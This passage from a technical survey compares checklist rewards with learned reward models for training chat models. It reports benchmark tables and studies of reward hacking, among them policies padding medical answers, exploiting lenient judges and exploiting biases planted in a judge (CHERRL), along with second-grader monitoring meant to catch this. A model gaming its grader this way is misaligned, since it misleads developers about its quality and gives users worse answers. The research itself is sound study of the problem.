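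Replacing DPO with GRPO, with the same reward model and still no planning, added another 16.3 points on WildBench. So the two papers needn't conflict. A good reward model can train a strong chat model online, but the comparison doesn't include online training with a checklist, which might have worked as well or better.

Both papers report lower scores on precise instructions after training with reward models. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, the IFEval score fell from 71.5 for the original Qwen model to 60.1 after RLMT. They blame the reward model, which has difficulty detecting whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". But fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score to 66.4, so the reward model can account for only part of the drop. In the run without planning, fine-tuning lowered the score to 61.6, and GRPO then raised it slightly to 63.0.

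The choice of reward model also matters a lot. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with planning and three different reward models. Its WildBench score was −1.6 after fine-tuning. The score rose to 38.1 with their usual Skywork model and 40.9 with its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, but fell to −5.9 with ArmoRM. With the newer Skywork model, however, the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, fell from 61.1 to 47.7.

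### The same training with different rewards

A later experiment comes closer to answering the question for online training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B several times with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. They changed only the reward, keeping the prompts, the number of responses and the training budget fixed. In the last two rows of the table, the reward combines the checklist with other scores, as described below.

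| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Checklist | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Checklist and global score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Checklist, global score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The checklist beat the reward model by 3 points on average, but nearly all of that lead came from IFEval. The two were close on IFBench, a harder test of precise instructions, and the reward model was slightly ahead on WritingBench. The DPO comparison showed the same split, but this one used a much newer reward model and online training.

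The checklist again used more compute. GPT-5 wrote the items and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B graded them, usually after reasoning at length, while the reward model needed one pass through an eight-billion-parameter network. Many of the training prompts also came from a dataset of explicit constraints, which suits a checklist. If the prompts had asked only for stories or advice, the reward model might well have trained the better model.

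### Why accuracy on labelled pairs can mislead

Before policy training, the reward model looked like the better grader. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, while Weng and colleagues' checklist alone scored 77.0%. The reward model also led on the benchmark's precise instructions, 66.2% to 54.4%, yet the policy trained with it scored 8.6 points lower on IFEval. The older Skywork-27B likewise beat RLCF's checklist on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it was worse at following instructions.

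A grader that does better on a benchmark can still produce worse training data, because training doesn't use all comparisons equally. Suppose two graders each score 1,000 pairs of responses, and a developer keeps the 400 pairs with the widest score gaps from each grader. Grader A is right on 90% of all its pairs but only 80% of those kept, perhaps because long responses produce both its widest gaps and its worst mistakes. Grader B is right on 80% of all its pairs but 95% of those kept. Grader A looks better on a benchmark, but its training data contains 80 wrong labels, compared with 20 for Grader B.

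Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the kind of mistake also affects training. Random mistakes on 25% of pairs push the policy in no particular direction and partly cancel out. A grader that is wrong on only 15% of pairs, but always in favour of the longer response, can teach the policy to write longer responses.

Many benchmarks' pairs also differ more than a policy's own samples do, so accuracy on them may not carry over to training.

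### The PPE experiment

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested which benchmark results predict how useful a reward model is for training. The PPE team trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original Llama model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected one. The team used the same draw for every reward model. It then trained each copy on the resulting pairs with DPO.

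Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models over six days in September 2024, and the team used those votes to calculate a Bradley-Terry score for each model.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 |
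| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| Skywork-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

Athene-RM-8B came second. The model trained with it scored 31 points higher than the untrained model. Assuming Arena's usual scale, people would choose the trained model's responses about 54% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters, produced no measurable improvement.

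The result for Skywork-27B seems to conflict with the DPO comparison at the start of this section, where training with it raised AlpacaEval by 11.3 points and easily beat training with ArmoRM. When people voted, the model trained with Skywork-27B did no better than the untrained model and ranked below the one trained with ArmoRM. The base models and prompts differed, so both results could be right. But a large gain on a benchmark judged by a language model may not mean that people prefer the new model.

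The best predictor of the Arena scores was accuracy on PPE's own pairs, which were labelled with votes from Chatbot Arena users. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. How well pairwise accuracy predicts the outcome therefore depends on whose preferences the labels record and what kind of responses they compare.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole chat models had almost no relation to how useful it was for training, perhaps because DPO learns from single prompts. Accuracy at identifying objectively correct answers helped predict training results, but less than accuracy at predicting human votes did. Maths was the most predictive subject. A reward model's weakest categories usually predicted the outcome better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

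The team reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the outcome. With nine reward models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared dozens of metrics, which makes a high correlation easier to find by luck. The voters, the benchmark's labels and most of the training prompts also came from the same website. The negative result for RewardBench is uncertain too, because the team chose reward models that already ranked highly there, which left little variation to measure. None of the nine reward models used a checklist, so we don't know whether the same metrics would predict how well a checklist trains a model.

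### The checklist or the judge

Checklist training always uses a judge model, so a good result could come from the judge rather than the checklist. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that gave one overall score. Those were prompted judges, not learned reward models, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about Athene-RM-8B or Skywork.

AMARIS revises its checklist during training. A language model diagnoses problems in the policy's responses, stores its notes, and consults earlier notes when it changes checklist items. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing, using GPT-OSS-120B to produce every reward. The table shows average scores across their seven benchmarks when all the prompts in a training set share one checklist.

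| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 46.3 |
| Judge without a checklist | 51.8 |
| Judge without a checklist, but with reference answers where available | 52.7 |
| First checklist, never revised | 53.1 |
| Final checklist, used from the start | 54.5 |
| Checklist revised during training | 54.8 |

Wu and colleagues credit the 2.1-point lead over the better judge to breaking quality into explicit criteria, but the table suggests that much of it came from improving those criteria. An unrevised checklist led that judge by only 0.4 points, and most of the remaining lead came from better items. The fairer comparison may be with the judge that saw no reference answers, since AMARIS's scoring formula doesn't include them either. The unrevised checklist led that judge by 1.3 points, but the checklist with better items led it by more.

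The other experiments differ on how much a checklist adds to a judge. In the RLCF comparison, removing the checklist lowered the InFoBench score by 8 points. In Weng and colleagues' training runs, training with a judge that had no checklist gave about the same IFEval score as training with the checklist (64.6 against 64.7), but a lower WritingBench score (53.2 against 57.9). Newer judges may be better at identifying a prompt's requirements without a checklist, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

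### Combined rewards

If the scores catch different mistakes, a developer can use several at once. Weng and colleagues' full reward has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- s_r is the checklist score, with 1 for each item met, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a fail, weighted by importance.
- s_g is a global score, an overall rating out of 10 from a judge without a checklist, divided by 10.
- s_c is the share of exact constraints, such as word limits, that a response passes when short programs check them.

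For prompts with at least one exact constraint, the reward is:

> R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

The weight α sets how much the global score counts. When there is nothing for a program to check, s_c drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps because responses become more alike in overall quality, which makes the global score less useful for telling them apart.

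The plain meeting email has a checklist score of 1.00 and the warm one has 0.50. Both pass the word-count check run by a program. If the judge gives them global scores of 7 and 9 out of 10, then with α at 1 the plain email gets (1.00 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.90 and the warm email gets 0.80. The warm email would score higher only if α were above 2.5. The global score is more useful for the curt "Can't come" email, which ties with the plain email on the checklist at 1.00. With a global score of 4, the curt email gets 0.80 and falls below the plain one.

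Weng and colleagues tested the parts separately on RewardBench 2 and in training. The table shows the overall benchmark score next to the average from the training runs.

| Reward | RewardBench 2 | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| Checklist and global score | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| Checklist, global score and code | 85.1 | 49.9 |

Adding the global score raised accuracy on the benchmark's labelled pairs by 7.7 points but improved the trained model by only 0.6. Adding code raised benchmark accuracy by just 0.4 points but improved the trained model by 2.1. Choosing the parts by their benchmark scores would have meant keeping the global score and perhaps dropping the code. The difference is probably because many training prompts had constraints that a program could check, and because the weight on the global score fell.

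Code also made the rewards steadier. Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts with exact constraints ten times. With code, the top-ranked response met every constraint 69.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% without it. Some improvement was inevitable because the same programs supplied part of the reward and checked the result. Stronger evidence is that rescoring moved a response from one side of its group's average to the other only 11.8% of the time, down from 18.6%. In GRPO and similar methods, such a move reverses the direction of the update.

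Using programs to help grade some checklist items doesn't always produce a better model. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, removing these programs lowered the instruction-tuned model's FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8. But when training started from Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, removing them raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3.

The full reward improved all four models that Weng and colleagues trained, by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. It also lengthened each training step from 313 seconds with simple rule-based rewards to 563. Scoring responses while the policy was still generating others cut this to 449 seconds, and a faster judge running on 16 extra graphics processors cut it to 337.

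The global score here comes from a prompted judge, and a learned reward model might provide a better one. On WritingBench, training with the global score alone added 2.8 points, while training with Skywork-Reward-V2 alone added 8.3. No ablation combines that reward model with a checklist, which seems the obvious next experiment.

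## What happens to agreement when a model is trained against one score

Two graders that agree on ordinary responses can disagree once a policy is trained against one of them, because training favours whatever that grader overrates. Suppose a checklist score and a reward model's score, put on the same scale, each equal a response's true quality plus an error. If quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the correlation between the graders is 0.5. For responses that score 2 points above average on the checklist, an average of 1 point comes from quality and 1 from error. The reward model doesn't share the checklist's errors, so it rates the same responses only 1 point above average.

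Those responses are still better than average. Training makes a policy worse when the changes that raise the error also lower quality. For instance, if the judge counts "I'm happy to fit around your morning" as a second date, the policy can learn to write vague offers instead of naming dates. Vague offers may have been rare in the responses used to measure agreement, so an error that hardly affected that measurement can affect most of the trained policy's output.

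In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern for learned reward models, using a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. As training went on, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Some errors do far more damage than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the worst are those among the best responses. They start from the usual training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving far from the starting model. The ideal policy under that objective is:

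> new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0.5, by about 148. About 63% of the trained model's responses score above 0.9, and less than 1% score below 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for how often the trained policy's response beats one from the starting model. The table shows its results for three invented graders, with β set to 0.1. Two of the graders put every response in the correct half but reverse the order within one half.

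| Grader | Pairs ordered correctly | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90.0% |
| Reverses the worse half | 75% | 89.8% |
| Reverses the better half | 75% | 59.5% |

The two flawed graders would score the same on a benchmark of random pairs. But training against one produces a policy almost as good as training against the perfect grader does, while training against the other loses most of the improvement (a 50% win rate means no improvement). Weakening the penalty further would push the second policy's win rate down towards 50%.

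The formula assumes that equally good responses always get the same score. A length bias breaks that assumption, so the result shows where errors matter most but not which errors real graders make.

### A checklist for telling good responses apart

Excellent responses are rare in the starting model's output, so preference pairs drawn from it seldom contain two of them. A stronger model can supply more, but a reward model trained on its responses may just learn its style. Zhang and colleagues used such responses to improve checklists. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist from the prompt, then revised it to distinguish between the two highest-scoring candidate responses. Some versions repeated the revision several times.

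In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed an infected clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised checklist added items on urgent imaging and on other nerves the clot could affect, and the responses then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on medical prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini marked the checklist items. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The accuracy columns show how often each kind of checklist agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs from Qwen3-8B (strong) and from the base model (weak).

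| Responses used to revise the checklist | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs | Win rate after training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker Gemini model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
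| Four pairs from 16 leading models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The results mostly fit the theory. Accuracy rose by up to 9 points on strong pairs and by less than 4 on weak pairs, and the trained models improved. But part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since ties counted as errors. This is also why some accuracies fall below 50%. In addition, the last checklist was slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the one above it, yet training against it produced the better model.

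GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists and judged the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both roles to rule out disagreement between the checklist writer and the judge. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, and scores on it rose too. In longer runs, models trained with checklists revised once or not at all peaked early and then declined quickly. Repeated revision with varied responses delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

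The same paper trained policies against learned reward models, with GPT-4.1 labelling the preference pairs. The policy trained against a reward model built on pairs from the base model had a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304, better than the unrevised checklist on win rate and about the same on HealthBench. Adding pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate to 30.7% but barely changed the HealthBench score, which was 0.303. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 also favoured. The best checklist beat both reward models, but they were trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, compared with 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2.

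### When the judge gives credit too easily

A checklist reward can go wrong because the judge passes items it should fail, or because the checklist leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested these separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run per domain and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses against the same checklists, so any difference in scores had to come from the judges.

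Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had just begun to pass and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members judged that the responses had not met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini in medicine, showed much the same rise as the original policy.

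The gap between the judges looked smaller before training. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains. Across the training runs, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many items as GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions.

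The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of items marked by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro F1). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

HealthBench scores for the medical runs followed a similar pattern, starting at 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while with GPT-OSS-120B it reached 0.316. Training with the weaker judge still improved the model on this benchmark, though stopping earlier would have improved it more.

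### A trained model that only the checklist graders prefer

HealthBench also scores responses against checklists, so it can't show whether the trained model improved in ways no checklist item covers. To find out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models chose between them twice, once using the checklists and once as rubric-free judges. The table counts majority verdicts and excludes ties. RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated checklists, also supplied the checklists for training.

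| Verdicts | Medical prompts with RubricHub checklists | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the trained model | 69 | 250 |
| Both favour the untrained model | 51 | 170 |
| Checklist graders favour the trained model, rubric-free judges the untrained one | 304 | 237 |
| Checklist graders favour the untrained model, rubric-free judges the trained one | 8 | 61 |
| **Total** | **432** | **718** |

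On the RubricHub prompts, checklist graders and rubric-free judges agreed only 28% of the time. The checklist graders nearly always favoured the trained model and the rubric-free judges nearly always favoured the untrained one, so chance alone would have produced 27% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.02. On HealthBench, they agreed 58% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.21. There is no comparable figure for pairs of responses from the untrained model, so we can't tell how much training contributed to the disagreement.

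The next table shows which items improved on the RubricHub prompts.

| What the item asks for | Share of total weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Good style or communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
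| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaving something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The first five kinds of item reward a response for containing something and carry 90% of the weight. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubric-free judges gave higher ratings only for completeness, where the average rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7. Conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80. Relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The safety rating also fell slightly, although safety disclaimers had increased more than anything else.

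Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the drop in overall quality to missing penalties. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be padded, misleading or slightly false. On HealthBench, where about 22% of the weight concerns errors or unwanted content, overall quality fell by only 0.24. This fits their explanation, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

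The rubric-free judges weren't entirely neutral. Their prompt included a separate rating for conciseness and an instruction to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one. That instruction would penalize some of what checklist training encouraged. It is reasonable for medical advice, but a judge asked only which answer was more helpful might have rated the trained model more favorably.

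### Is the problem how the items are added up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes much of it to the weighted sum. Under a sum, a response that misses the crucial advice can make up the points by adding things nobody asked for. When one user wrote, "My baby has a fever," a policy trained on a weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which warned against burying an emergency referral in a long answer.

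The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists with GRPO and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score under a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points.

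The researchers then kept the training judge and the items fixed and changed only how they combined the items. One version used all-or-nothing groups of related items, and another used a single overall rating. Both recovered some of the lost appropriateness, as the table shows. In the rewritten groups, a language model turned each group of items into a short description that included what would make a response fail.

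| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum with an added item on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with an added item on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

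Changing the weights instead left appropriateness at 25.3. Halving the maximum length made responses 42% shorter but brought appropriateness only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because regrouping did not change the items' wording. But regrouping recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Keeping the sum and adding one item, which checked whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the user, recovered 8.2 points. The added item closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so some gain was to be expected. The gain also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the original checklists were missing something. Regrouping and the added item together recovered 17.1 points, which still left the model 11 points below where it had started.

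A test on the untrained model's answers also gives mixed support for grouping. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but barely changed the grouped score (−0.3), so grouping removes that reward, as the paper argues. However, deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points and the grouped score by only 0.8, probably because the answers already failed most groups and had few points to lose.

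Results outside medicine suggest that summing checklist items isn't harmful by itself. Training on a weighted sum lowered scores on four general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Regrouping the same items recovered at most 3.2 points in science. The rule for combining items clearly matters, but what the items reward seems to matter at least as much. If a checklist rewards extra material and barely penalises padding, summing the items makes that weakness easier to exploit.

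One way to find items missing from a checklist is to look for bad responses that pass it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a response that satisfies every item but has a serious defect, and the checklist is then revised to catch that defect. In the paper's simplest example, the original checklist asks only about the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia passes. Across nine sets of preference pairs, the revised checklists picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for checklists written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method in *Chasing the Tail*. The revision happens before training, so it catches only the weaknesses that the attacking model finds.

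### Watching for the split during training

A second grading model can show when training has started to go wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini's checklist grades. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to test prompts not used in training. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training response.

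In medicine, both scores for the eight-billion-parameter model rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. The decline did not show in the training reward, because the weighted share of training items that GPT-4o-mini marked as passed stayed close to 100%. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

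The size of the gap means little by itself, since Claude may be stricter. A fixed difference in strictness would keep the two curves the same distance apart, so the warning sign is one curve rising while the other falls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the stronger judge's bias changes with the responses. For example, a judge that penalizes bullet points would give lower scores as the policy used more of them, even if the content stayed as good.

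One remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step, using the same remaining items for every response to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one item then earns credit only some of the time. Dropping about half the items raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined after their peaks, and the peaks were little higher than with the full checklist (31.5% against 31.2% in medicine, and 69.8% against 67.5% in science). A developer with a second grader could get much of the same benefit by keeping the checkpoint that grader scores highest. Nearly every result comes from a single training run.

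### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows for certain which bias the policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to a judge. Their environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary checklist score if the response has a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format. The policy trains on the total, and the researchers track the ordinary score separately.

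The experiments covered all four biases on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of prompts with detailed instructions). In six of the eight runs, the total kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the bias. The table shows when exploitation began. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses early in training, and a lower ratio means it was more common in unsuccessful ones.

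| Dataset | Added bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy took longer to exploit a bias when the favoured feature tended to appear in poor responses. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order makes sense because rewarding good responses also reinforces the features they contain. A bias towards a feature of good responses is also hard to detect before training, because a judge with that bias will still rank many responses correctly.

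### When both graders share the bias

Adding a second grader reveals a bias only if that grader doesn't share it. If both graders overrate confident responses, training can raise both scores together, and their agreement will look reassuring. This may have happened in CHERRL. The model trained on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of precise instructions, down from 31.7 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better response, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and the 8.5 from training without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may favor the same patterns, though differences this small could also be noise.

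*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides clearer evidence. Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the one used in training, also graded the medical model trained on the weighted sum. Its scores showed a gain of 17.7 points in coverage and a loss of 8.2 in appropriateness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's showed a gain of 5.5 and a loss of 28.1. A developer who checked with Doubao-lite alone might have thought the gain was worth the loss.

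Using a judge from another model family doesn't settle the matter either. In science, the same paper had two judges compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric. Where a judge had a clear preference, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model about 90% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 1%. The trained model's answers were more complete but more repetitive, and the judges disagreed about whether the extra content was worth the length. Adding a third judge would produce a majority but wouldn't resolve this disagreement about what makes an answer good.

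A second grader also needs different criteria from the first. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel caught items that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly passed, but the panel still favoured the trained model over the untrained one when it used the same checklists. Its preference changed only when it judged without them.

A warning sign that needs no second grader has the same limit. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the checklist in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the checklist. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns the checklist's criteria. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest checklist score. The comparison takes little compute and can help decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal anything the checklist leaves out.

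Most of these studies use judge models as the second grader, so they don't show what a learned reward model would have caught. In the exception, Leng and colleagues' writing experiment, the reward model and the checklist barely agreed among the better responses. Athene-RM-8B might be a poor check on a policy trained with medical checklists, because it tends to favour long, heavily formatted responses and could reward the same padding. A newer reward model that marks down long answers might penalise useful detail along with the padding. If the policy trains against a reward model instead, a checklist should be good at catching broken word limits and missing dates, but it won't catch flattery or needless length unless it includes items for them.
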